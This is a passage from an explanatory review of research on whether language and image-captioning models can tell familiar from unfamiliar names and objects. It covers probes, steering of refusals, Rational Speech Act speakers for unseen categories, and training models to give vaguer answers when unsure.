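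Interventions mostly agreed with this account. Activating the "known answer" features made Claude invent a sport for Batkin, and suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". However, activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also selected these prompts from cases where their method had worked.

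### When a familiar name releases a wrong answer

The same circuit can explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Claude declined to answer when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study.

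None of the "known answer" features from the earlier prompts were active for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed "can't answer". When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, "can't answer" became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer. Claude seems to have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it had no paper to name.

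A familiar name is a reasonable clue to what a model knows, since it probably knows more about famous people than obscure ones. But a familiar name doesn't show whether the model knows a particular fact about that person. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what Claude knows or only a plausible guess based on the name.

### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

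*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and factual accuracy on the same names. It tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 invented names of each type. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was or what the place was.

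Brzezinka trained linear probes but also tried a simpler measurement that needs no labels. If a₁, a₂, … are the activations of the neurons in one layer at the end of the prompt, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity. If 100 neurons share the activity equally, the IPR is 0.01. The entropy S is higher when activity is more spread out. The hypothesis was that recalling something familiar might concentrate activity more than making something up.

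For athletes, the better of these two measures gave the AUROCs below. The last two columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five sampled answers.

| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 | 16 |
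| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's activations distinguished famous athletes from the others almost perfectly, yet under strict grading it couldn't describe any of them without an error. In a typical mistake, it correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won. Strict grading was somewhat too harsh, because an answer cut off by the length limit could count as wrong. But even under lenient grading, which forgave omissions and penalised only serious errors, only 6 of its 42 descriptions passed.

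The difference between the two trends is easy to overstate. Telling Lewandowski from an invented athlete is simple, and a score near 1 leaves larger models little room to improve. When Brzezinka ran the same tests on two of Google's Gemma 4 models, the average AUROC for famous against invented names rose with size, from 0.83 to 0.91. Scores were lowest for athletes and musicians, where the famous examples were mostly known in Poland.

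### Familiarity or the form of a name

A model may respond differently to invented names for reasons unrelated to whether they appeared in its training data. In one of Brzezinka's several tests of this, token count alone, without any model, separated the names of famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.681 under one tokeniser and 0.612 under another. Tokenisers tend to give common strings their own tokens, so a name's length in tokens partly reflects how common it is.

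Comparing famous with obscure names is the most useful control because all the names are real. The measures separated these about as well as they separated famous from invented names, so strange spelling can't be the main explanation. But if the measures tracked only familiarity, they should have had trouble separating obscure names from invented ones, and they scored around 0.8 on the larger models. Part of the signal may therefore come from the form of the name, or some of the obscure athletes may have appeared in the models' training data.

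Each score comes from the best of many layers, so the score expected by chance is higher than 0.5. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes and picked the best layer again each time, about one shuffle in twenty scored above 0.70 to 0.72. The smallest model's score of 0.699 for obscure against invented names is therefore close to what chance could produce, while its 0.946 for famous against invented names is well above that range.

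Probes can also depend on how a question begins. The questions about people started with the Polish for "Who is" and those about cities with the Polish for "What is". Probes trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on the other groups, but a probe trained on cities scored as low as 0.637 on athletes. Brzezinka then gave the questions about cities and writers the same opening. Probes trained on writers now scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, scoring 0.816 in the largest model, so the opening words didn't fully explain the low scores.

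Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used probes to predict whether a model would decline or give a wrong answer, and compared them with classifiers based only on features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. The probes were more accurate than the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, which was within the noise, although a similar probe did much better in that model on two other question sets.

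### Signals about correctness

Predicting whether a model will get a particular fact right is harder than telling whether it recognises a name. Brzezinka used probes to separate the famous athletes that a model described correctly from those it got wrong. A probe scored 0.929 on the 11B model but only 0.584 on the 1.5B model, where the grading threshold was different. The lower score was below what a probe had achieved with shuffled labels. With 42 athletes and such erratic results, the study doesn't establish a reliable signal for correctness.

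Checking whether five sampled answers agreed seemed to work better, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.87 in the three larger models. But that test included the obscure and invented athletes, whom the models could hardly describe correctly, so some of its success probably came from distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents whose activation differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out questions the model declined to answer. The best one in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.732. It also activated on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

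Kazei found large differences between models. On two standard sets of trivia questions, a probe for correctness in Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points. That was 5.7 times the margin in Qwen3-1.7B on one set and 2.2 times on the other. The Llama probe also kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when Kazei trained it on one question set and tested it on another. Qwen3-4B did little better than Qwen3-1.7B, so size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This training could have strengthened the signal, but a comparison of three model families isn't enough to show that it did.

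Even when a signal predicts errors, the model may not be using it. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for features that were more active when the model was uncertain but still right, and for others that were more active when it was confident but wrong. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options in multiple-choice questions.

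In Llama, Patel and colleagues found 700 features linked only to uncertainty, 255 linked only to errors and 102 linked to both. Suppressing the error-only features one at a time changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points, while suppressing a single uncertainty feature in a late layer cut accuracy by more than 10 points. These categories aren't very stable, because only 7.5% of the error-only features stayed in that group when the researchers used a looser cutoff for confidence. Features that affect the answer may also be more reliable predictors of whether it is correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that such features predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than features chosen without regard to whether they affect the answer.

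Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026. Brzezinka cites Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who predicted accuracy from the question alone in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their predictions don't show that the models use the signal.

### Different models decline for different reasons

The default that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, which is to decline to answer, doesn't seem to be universal. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that its training data probably contained, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got about two-thirds of these obscure questions wrong and never declined one. All 147 of its refusals were for questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model appears to answer by default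 and to decline when a question contains a recent date, even though it can't correctly answer many questions about older facts either.

Kazei also tried to turn Qwen3's wrong answers into refusals by steering. Three directions could make most of the replies open like a refusal, usually with a phrase beginning "As". But only about a third of the replies went on to decline, and the rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with such a phrase, without steering, produced the same proportion of refusals. The directions therefore seem to control how the reply begins, and a refusal sometimes follows from those first words.

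The steering results in Gemma 2 2B may overstate how often the model refused. Kazei found that 87% of refusal openings became full refusals when the added vector was longer than the model's own state, but only 30–40% did with smaller vectors. Ferrando and colleagues used vectors about twice as long as the state and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases, so their method would count a reply as a refusal even if it began by declining and then answered anyway. Their experiment with edited weights avoids oversized vectors but still relies on counting phrases.

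The Bielik models almost never declined to answer. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged declining. But Gemma 4 12B received the same prompts and declined in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma 4 model didn't decline in all five attempts for any athlete. Gemma 4 12B's activations separated famous from invented names less well than Bielik's did, so a clearer signal can't explain why it declined more often. Brzezinka attributes the difference to how developers trained the models.

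## Wrong names for new objects as a test

Probing and steering require access to a network's activations, but a simpler test uses only the words it produces. Researchers show a model an object from a category left out of its training and count naming errors, such as "horse" for a cat. Zarrieß and Schlangen (2019), in *Know What You Don't Know*, ran this test on a network that writes short descriptions of objects in photographs. For five of the six categories tested, most of its descriptions contained a wrong name. A different way of choosing words made wrong names rarer, but it didn't make the network better at detecting new objects.

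### Six categories left out of training

In a reference game, a speaker sees a picture with one object marked and has to describe that object so that a listener can pick it out. RefCOCO is a collection of descriptions that people wrote while playing such a game with COCO photographs. People can work around a missing name, as players did when they wrote "right thingy" and "left blue" for two objects that were hard to identify.

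Zarrieß and Schlangen ran the test with cats, horses, cups, bottles, buses and trains. For each category, they moved every training image that contained such an object to the test set and trained a separate generator on the rest. The generator for the cat test, for example, was trained on images of dogs, horses and people, but none that contained a cat. An image network called VGG turned the marked part of the image into a vector, from which a second network produced a description one word at a time, much as a language model does.

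The study has two measures, both computed over all the descriptions generated for objects of the missing category:

wrong-noun share = (descriptions with the name of another COCO category) / (all descriptions)

no-noun share = (descriptions without any noun) / (all descriptions)

COCO's categories don't overlap, so the name of any category other than the object's own must be wrong. If the object is a cat, "left horse" counts towards the first share and "left black" towards the second. "Left thingy" and more general words such as "animal" count towards neither.

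Zarrieß and Schlangen concluded that the plain generator often "does not know what it does not know". The generator used a wrong category noun in 40% of its descriptions of bottles and in 61% to 76% for the other five categories. It left out the noun in 28% of its bottle descriptions but in only 7% of its bus descriptions.

### Choosing words by simulating a listener

To make the generator more cautious, they adapted an idea from the study of human conversation. In a rational speech act model, a speaker chooses words by working out how a listener would interpret them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, start from a literal listener, who knows only which words are true of which objects:

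L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is what the speaker might mean, u is the utterance, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true of s and 0 otherwise. The speaker then prefers utterances that lead this listener to the right answer:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp( α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)] )

C(u) is the cost of an utterance, such as its length. If C(u) is the same for all utterances, the formula reduces to L₀(s | u)^α, so α controls how strongly the speaker favours the most helpful utterance.

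Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker means the blue circle. If the speaker says "blue", the listener has a one in two chance of choosing correctly, whereas "circle" fits only the intended object. With α = 1, the speaker is twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue", and with α = 2, four times as likely.

*Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) had already built a speaker of this kind from neural networks, which learned what words mean from examples. In such games the speaker knows what the object is and only has to distinguish it from the others. Zarrieß and Schlangen wanted a speaker that could cope with not knowing what the object is, so they gave the simulated listener beliefs about its category. If r is the object and c ranges over the known categories, the probability of an utterance is

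P(u | r) = Σ_c P(u, c | r) = Σ_c P(c | r) · P(u | c, r)

They then assumed that the choice of words depends only on the category and not on the particular object, which replaces P(u | c, r) with P(u | c). That quantity is easy to estimate by counting how often people used a word for objects of each known category. The listener's score becomes

L₀(r | u) ∝ Σ_c P(c | r) · P(u | c)

and the reasoning speaker combines it with the plain generator, S₀:

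S₁(u | r) = S₀(u | r) · L₀(r | u)^α

The program builds the description one word at a time, choosing the word that scores highest under this formula. Zarrieß and Schlangen set α to 2 and raised the exponent to 4 for any word already in the description, to discourage repetition. The program has no list of nouns. A word like "left" scores well because people use it for every kind of object, while "bus" scores well only if the object is probably a bus.

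### "Left" or "bus"

Zarrieß and Schlangen illustrate this with three categories and two words. "Left" has a probability of 0.5 whatever the category, and "bus" has a probability of 0.9 for the first category and 0.1 for the other two. If the listener has no idea of the category, each gets a probability of 1/3:

L₀(bus) = (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.37

L₀(left) = (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5

For a listener who is fairly sure the object is a bus, their example uses category probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. Lowering the first to 0.8 fixes this:

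L₀(bus) = 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.74

L₀(left) = 0.5

Now suppose the plain generator prefers "bus", with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for "left". With α = 2, the scores are:

| | "bus" | "left" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 0.6 | 0.4 | "bus" |
| Category unknown | 0.6 · 0.37² ≈ 0.08 | 0.4 · 0.5² = 0.10 | "left" |
| Probably a bus | 0.6 · 0.74² ≈ 0.33 | 0.4 · 0.5² = 0.10 | "bus" |

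The choice switches when the probability of the first category passes about 0.39, a little above 1/3. The choice also depends on α. With α = 1, "bus" would win by 0.22 to 0.20 even when the category is unknown.

The speaker's category probabilities limit how well it can avoid wrong names. If they gave a train a 0.8 probability of being a bus, the speaker would call it a bus.

The formula also omits a term from Bayes' rule, which would divide each listener score by P(u), the word's overall probability. This matters because the speaker compares scores for different words. If the three categories were equally common, P(u) would be 0.37 for "bus" and 0.5 for "left", so with an unknown category both words would get the same score and the listener would no longer favour "left". The score therefore measures how likely people are to use a word for the object, rather than how well the word singles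 the object out. The simulated listener does not take the other objects in the picture into account. Zarrieß and Schlangen left that for future work.

### Fewer wrong names, but mixed success with a listener

In all six categories, the reasoning speaker used fewer wrong nouns than the plain generator and left out the noun more often. Each table cell gives the plain generator's result, then the reasoning speaker's. The last two columns show how often a separate listener program found the right object.

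| Missing category | Wrong noun | No noun | Found in the same image | Found among similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.606 → 0.484 | 0.107 → 0.193 | 0.516 → 0.603 | 0.343 → 0.386 |
| Horse | 0.683 → 0.572 | 0.085 → 0.300 | 0.644 → 0.589 | 0.096 → 0.150 |
| Cup | 0.627 → 0.332 | 0.079 → 0.172 | 0.721 → 0.674 | 0.483 → 0.540 |
| Bottle | 0.398 → 0.166 | 0.275 → 0.562 | 0.502 → 0.517 | 0.275 → 0.306 |
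| Bus | 0.743 → 0.612 | 0.066 → 0.247 | 0.789 → 0.759 | 0.405 → 0.361 |
| Train | 0.759 → 0.558 | 0.166 → 0.370 | 0.658 → 0.667 | 0.202 → 0.305 |

The reasoning speaker still used a wrong noun in more than half of its descriptions of horses, buses and trains. The biggest improvement was for cups, where the share of descriptions with a wrong noun fell by about 30 percentage points. But the share with no noun rose by only 9 points, while the share with some other noun rose from 29% to 50%. The study didn't examine whether these other nouns were sensible general words or wrong words that weren't on the list of category names.

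A description without a name is only useful if a listener can still find the object. Zarrieß and Schlangen tested this with a program that had trained on all the categories and also received the true category of every object. It scored each candidate object by

L_eval(r | u, c_r) = S_eval(u | r) · P(n_u | c_r)

where S_eval is a generator trained on the full data, c_r is the object's true category and n_u is the noun in the description. The second factor is close to zero if people hardly ever use that noun for that category, so the program is unlikely to accept "brown cat" as a description of a dog.

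When the candidates were the objects in the same image, the reasoning speaker did better for three categories and worse for three. Dropping a wrong name can remove useful information. If a bus is on a street full of pedestrians, for example, "truck" still fits the bus better than it fits anything else there.

The other test placed each object among four from similar categories, such as a cat among dogs and cows. Here the reasoning speaker did better for every category except buses. The listener found the horses from the plain generator's descriptions only 9.6% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random, so the wrong names were misleading it. In one example, the plain generator described a horse as "left person", while the reasoning speaker's description, "left black", let the listener find it. However, wrong nouns may mislead the listener program more than they would a person. Someone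 who hears "the dog" and sees one cat and no dogs will probably work out what the speaker means.

### What a wrong name shows

If a model often gives new objects the wrong names, that is evidence that it isn't using a signal of familiarity to choose its words. The model may still have such a signal.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested whether four image-captioning networks were more uncertain when they named objects wrongly. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the next word. Wrong object names were more common at higher entropies in all four networks. One network had an entropy of 0.58 when it wrote "motorcycle" for an ordinary motorcycle and 4.80 for one covered in vines. It had an entropy of 5.29 when it wrongly wrote "cake" for candles.

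Xiao and Wang picked these examples by hand, and the overall relationship was weak. They also estimated how much of the uncertainty came from the networks' lack of knowledge, by training several copies and measuring how much they disagreed. This estimate had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.36 with naming errors. The pictures were ordinary ones, not pictures of new categories. But the results still show that a network can give a wrong name even when its own probabilities indicate uncertainty. When Xiao and Wang penalised uncertain words during word selection, the networks made fewer errors but scored somewhat lower on standard measures of caption quality.

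A model can also give a wrong name because the preceding words make it likely. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that, depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions for ordinary test images mentioned an object that wasn't there. One model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture with no fork. A network that saw only the preceding words also predicted "fork", while one that saw only the picture predicted things like a bowl and a carrot. The models that most often mentioned absent objects tended to make errors that the preceding words could explain.

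### Why fewer wrong names don't show awareness

Zarrieß and Schlangen set the reasoning speaker's P(c | r) by hand, giving every known category the same probability. The model was therefore as uncertain as possible about every object, and its apparent caution did not come from recognising that an object was new.

With equal probabilities for K categories, the listener's score is

L₀(r | u) ∝ (1/K) · Σ_c P(u | c)

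The object r no longer appears on the right-hand side, so each word's score is the same for a cat the generator has never seen as for a dog like thousands in its training data. The reasoning speaker is in effect the plain generator with a fixed penalty on words that suit only a few categories. That penalty would also make it less likely to use the word "dog" for a picture of a dog.

Zarrieß and Schlangen acknowledge this. They set aside the problem of estimating uncertainty, as earlier work on new categories had done, and asked what a speaker should do once it is uncertain. Their experiment answers that question reasonably well. For it to test awareness, the category probabilities would have to come from the model's own processing of the picture, or at least from a separate novelty detector, and be more spread out for new objects than for known ones.

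### Known objects, blurred pictures and missing words

A speaker that recognises when an object is new should avoid naming it, but should still name familiar objects. The control is to test the same speakers on known categories, but the 2019 study doesn't report the two naming measures for those. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how many of the wrong names were due to novelty.

Later work on RefCOCO suggests that the error rate for known categories can vary widely. In *Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2024), people judged models' descriptions of 200 objects from categories in the training data. When the models were given only the marked object, one network gave a false name for 10.5% of the objects. Another, built on the language model GPT-2, did so for 46.5%, which is higher than the 2019 generator's figure for bottles,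 a category missing from that generator's training data. The two studies counted errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but the results show that models can have a high rate of wrong names even for categories they were trained on.

In the same study, people describing clear pictures left out the type of object 6% of the time, so a missing noun is weak evidence of doubt. In a picture of two dogs, "the left one" may be the quickest way to say which dog is meant.

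Blurred or noisy pictures are another useful control, because they make a familiar object hard to recognise. Junker and Zarrieß replaced some of the pixels in the marked area with random noise. For the more accurate of the two networks, still without any view of the surroundings, the results were:

| Pixels replaced | Correct type | False name | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
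| Half | 66.5% | 28.0% | 4.0% |
| All | 1.5% | 75.5% | 19.5% |

With half the pixels gone, false names nearly tripled, while the network left out the object's type slightly less often. Even a network given nothing of the object except its size and position usually named something. Junker and Zarrieß trained a separate network for each noise level, so these networks had many degraded pictures in their training. But the descriptions used for training came from people who had seen the clear pictures. This probably taught the networks to guess the noun, since they were never rewarded for leaving it out when the picture was bad.

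A test of new categories should include degraded pictures of known ones. If a model responds to both the same way, it may be reacting to difficulty in general rather than to novelty. The test should also keep the surroundings the same. When given the rest of the picture, the network correctly named 66% of the completely hidden objects, often because others of the same kind were nearby. A correct name therefore doesn't prove that the model recognised the object.

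In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) test newer models using a similar distinction between unknown objects and poorly visible ones. They ask whether a picture shows, for example, a particular moth, then repeat the question with three wrong names. A model counts as recognising the moth if it answers all four questions correctly, which would happen one time in sixteen by random guessing. They then degrade the pictures that the model recognised until it fails. This separates the two causes of failure but doesn't show whether the model detects the difference.

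A model may also recognise an object but be unable to name it. In *Deep Compositional Captioning*, Hendricks, Venugopalan and colleagues (2015) removed all captions mentioning any of eight objects, including zebras, buses and pizzas, from a captioning system's training data. They still trained its image classifier to recognise all eight, and its language component on text that contained their names. The system never produced any of the names, and described a zebra as "Two giraffes are eating grass in the field".

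The system lacked a connection between the classifier's output and the word. When Hendricks and colleagues gave each missing word a copy of a similar known word's connections, the system's average F1 score for including the missing words when appropriate rose from 0 to 39.8%. Its caption for the same picture was now about two zebras. Before the change, a tester counting wrong names would have concluded that the system didn't recognise zebras.

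The 2019 experiment can't rule out this explanation. Removing every picture with a cat also removed nearly all the descriptions containing the word "cat", so the generator's training included no examples of the object and few of its name. Its image network may still have been trained on cats, because developers usually pretrain VGG on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) had warned about this problem in tests of supposedly new categories. Six of the ten new categories in one test, and seven of the twelve in another, were among the 1,000 that ImageNet networks train on. The overlapping categories included Persian cats and mugs.

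To test whether wrong names come from a missing word or from unfamiliarity with the object, researchers could train a generator on cats and then block the word "cat" when it writes. If it called cats "dogs" as often as a generator that had never trained on cats, the wrong names would mostly reflect the missing word. If it switched to descriptions like "left black" while the other generator kept saying "dog", familiarity would be affecting its answers. The reverse control gives the model a name for an object that is new to it. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) does this by pairing pictures of novel objects with invented words in the prompt.

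The instructions and the scoring must also allow for answers that express uncertainty. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) told models to answer with only the object's name. Accuracy fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 when moderate noise covered the object, but a model that followed the instruction could not say it was unsure.

Even when a model expresses doubt, a program that searches for wrong nouns may miss it, because "possibly a dog" contains the same noun as "a dog". Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, found that the measure introduced by Rohrbach and colleagues counted 49% to 59% of hedged mentions as errors, depending on the model. This matters little for the 2019 generator, whose descriptions were a few words long. In the four newer models that Hsu and colleagues tested, 4% to 5% of object mentions didn't assert that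 the object was there, and 6% to 9% of the mentions that did were false. For models like these, counting nouns could misclassify cautious descriptions as naming errors.

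## Falling back on a more general word or a description

Someone who sees a cat for the first time and has no name for it could guess its name, use a broader word, describe it, invent a name, ask what it is or say they don't know. Each reply is a clue to what the speaker has noticed, but each has more than one possible explanation.

| Reply | For a cat | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
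|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring name | "horse" | The speaker mistakes it for a horse | The speaker lacks the word and stretches the nearest one |
| A more general name | "an animal" | The speaker knows the broad kind and avoids a guess | The broad word is more common, or is all the listener needs |
| A description | "the furry one on the left" | The speaker sees the object but has no name for it | A name is unnecessary |
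| A coined name | "a purr-dog" | The speaker treats it as a new kind of thing | Wordplay |
| A question | "What is that?" | The speaker has noticed a gap and wants to fill it | A conversational habit |
| An admission | "I don't know what that is" | The speaker has noticed a gap | A learned phrase |

*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) ranks image models' replies by how informative they are. From worst to best, the replies are a wrong name, declining to answer, a generic name ("dog" for a Samoyed), a more specific but still incomplete name ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), and the exact name. This ranking is a poor guide to whether a model recognises that an input is unfamiliar, because it puts declining to answer second from last, even though that is the most direct sign that the model has noticed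 a gap in its knowledge.

### What people do without a name

People often disagree about names even for ordinary objects. In *The Bank of Standardized Stimuli (BOSS)*, a set of 480 photographs for psychology experiments, an average of only 64% of participants gave the most common name for a picture. *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English* (van Hoef, Lynott and Connell, 2024) therefore provides a weighted list of names for each picture instead of a single correct answer. A test that accepts only one name will count some reasonable replies as errors.

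Naming studies also let people say why they can't name an object. In *Naming in a multilingual context*, a study of Kannada speakers in India, participants wrote one code if they didn't know the object, another if they knew the object but not its name, and a third if the name was on the tip of their tongue. *PicPsy*, a study of Spanish-speaking children and adults, counts the same three replies separately. If a model only outputs a wrong name, any of these three could be the reason.

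Young children often apply a word too widely, which psychologists call overextension. *Logical word learning* gives the example of a child who treats all women as aunts, and describes a computer model of how such errors arise. With almost no examples, the model is equally unlikely to call anyone an "uncle". Within five examples it applies the word to everyone in the parents' generation, and by 14 it applies it only to the men in that generation. A learner that can tell people apart can therefore still overextend a word, because the examples so far haven't ruled out the wider meaning.

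Children can also understand a word they don't produce. *Young Toddlers' Word Comprehension Is Flexible and Efficient* measured how much toddlers looked at each picture when they heard its name, and later recorded what they called it themselves. One child called a picture of a mouth "lip-gloss". Toddlers looked at the right picture 65% of the time if they later used the same name for it and 62% if they used a different one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some of the different names may have been acceptable alternatives, so the comparison isn't purely between right and wrong names. Still, a child's choice of word seems to be a weak guide to what the child understands.

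### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and described this cooperation with a set of maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs. The maxim of quality is to say only what you have good reason to believe.

Being informative and being truthful can conflict when a speaker is unsure. Suppose someone asks where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born. "Victoria" is more informative than "Australia", but a speaker who knows only that Peiper is Australian has no good reason to name a state. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) use the term "Gricean retreat" for moving to the more general answer to stay truthful.

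To fall back on a more general word or a description, a model must have a signal of doubt and use it. Srinivas and colleagues looked for both in Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text, so researchers can check how often a name appeared in it.

### Real and invented names in Pythia

The test used unfinished sentences about roughly 4,500 facts, covering eight relations: where a person was born or died, where a company started or has its headquarters, which network first aired a programme, who owns a product, what genre a musician plays, and what position an athlete plays. For each fact, Google's Gemma 4 31B helped write three versions of the sentence, each with more context than the last. It also invented replacement names of a similar background and wrote ten vague endings, such as "his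 hometown" or "a region in his country".

Srinivas and colleagues then searched the Pile for 1,000 names from each relation, half of them real and half invented. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training portion, depending on the relation, and the median invented name appeared between zero and two times. The invented names were therefore mostly new to the models.

A linear probe used each model's activations at the last token of the name to predict whether the name was real. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters and lower for smaller ones. It worked best on layers just before the middle of the network, similar to those where Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names. It did worst on people's places of birth and death, where the invented names appeared most often in the Pile.

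A second probe, tested only on the models with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, used the activations just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be specific or generic. It did no better than chance in the early layers but did well in the later ones, especially in the larger model. The labels for the answers came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, which agreed with human annotators 87.4% of the time.

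This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe on the later layers may be detecting little more than the next word. The model computes the probabilities for its next word from the final state at this position. If it always picks the most probable word, that state determines whether the answer begins with "a" or "Victoria", and so often whether it is specific. If the probe is mostly detecting the next word, that would also explain why it was less accurate when the model sampled its words at random.

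The large majority of the models' answers were specific, for both real and invented names. The specific answers about real people were often right. An invented person has no correct birthplace, so a specific answer was usually a fabrication.

One possible explanation is that the model starts with a specific word and then has to continue from it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore also measured the surprisal of complete answers, which, like perplexity, is higher for less probable text. They compared vague but correct endings with specific ones that were wrong for the invented name. The smaller models assigned lower surprisal to the vague endings, while the larger models assigned lower surprisal to the specific ones. The tendency to favour specific endings also grew with the amount of context.

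Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have what they need to fall back on a more general answer but lack a policy for doing so. The evidence that they lack this policy is weaker than it looks, because Pythia models are base models, which are trained to predict text. Documents about obscure cyclists contain phrases like "born in Victoria" much more often than "born in a region in his country", because the writers looked up the birthplace. A model that predicts text well should therefore expect a specific place, even if it can't predict which one. Some of the vague endings would also break the maxim of quantity by giving too little information. For example, someone unsure where Peiper was born would not say he was born in "his birthplace".

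The first probe may be detecting how the names look, a common problem with such probes. A language model generated all the invented names, and the study doesn't report how well a classifier could identify them from spelling alone. Srinivas and colleagues also didn't run a causal test, in which they would change the familiarity signal and see whether the answers became more or less specific, so the signal might have some influence that was too weak to change the overall preference.

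### Vague answers without doubt

Image models often have the opposite problem and give answers that are too generic. When Angheben and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify cars and aircraft, almost 75% of its answers were correct but generic. When they ran the model 64 times on each picture and kept the best answer, the results were much more specific and more often correct. They conclude that the model has more knowledge than its first answer shows, and suggest that it uses generic words because these are more common in its training data. A generic answer may therefore not be a sign of caution.

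The best of 64 answers is a generous measure because the researchers use the correct label to pick it. A model that guessed at random among 20 types of aircraft would pick the right one at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time. The researchers' main point doesn't depend on this. A program that answered "aircraft" to every picture of an aircraft would always be right, even if it couldn't tell which types it could identify.

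A better test is whether a model gives more general answers when it is unsure. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four recent models to do this and then tested them.

### Training a model to retreat

Ellinger and Groh asked the models when and where famous people were born and died. Before the extra training, Mistral's Ministral 3 3B gave a correct date 38% of the time. Cutting its answers down to the year raised this to 75%, because many of the wrong dates had the right year but the wrong day or month. Instructing the model to give only as much detail as it could reliably provide raised accuracy only to 39%.

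Each training answer was the most precise value shared by at least 16 of 20 sampled answers to a question. If the samples gave different days in 1879 for Einstein's birth, for example, the training answer was "1879". If there was no such value at any level of detail, the training answer was "I don't know". The models were also trained on other kinds of questions, using the level of detail at which a model could pick out the correct answer from 20 alternatives.

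Their score for an answer is 0 if the model declines, −1 if it is wrong, and otherwise a value G that depends on its precision. For a date that narrows the time down to w years,

G = log(1000 / w) / log(1000 · 365)

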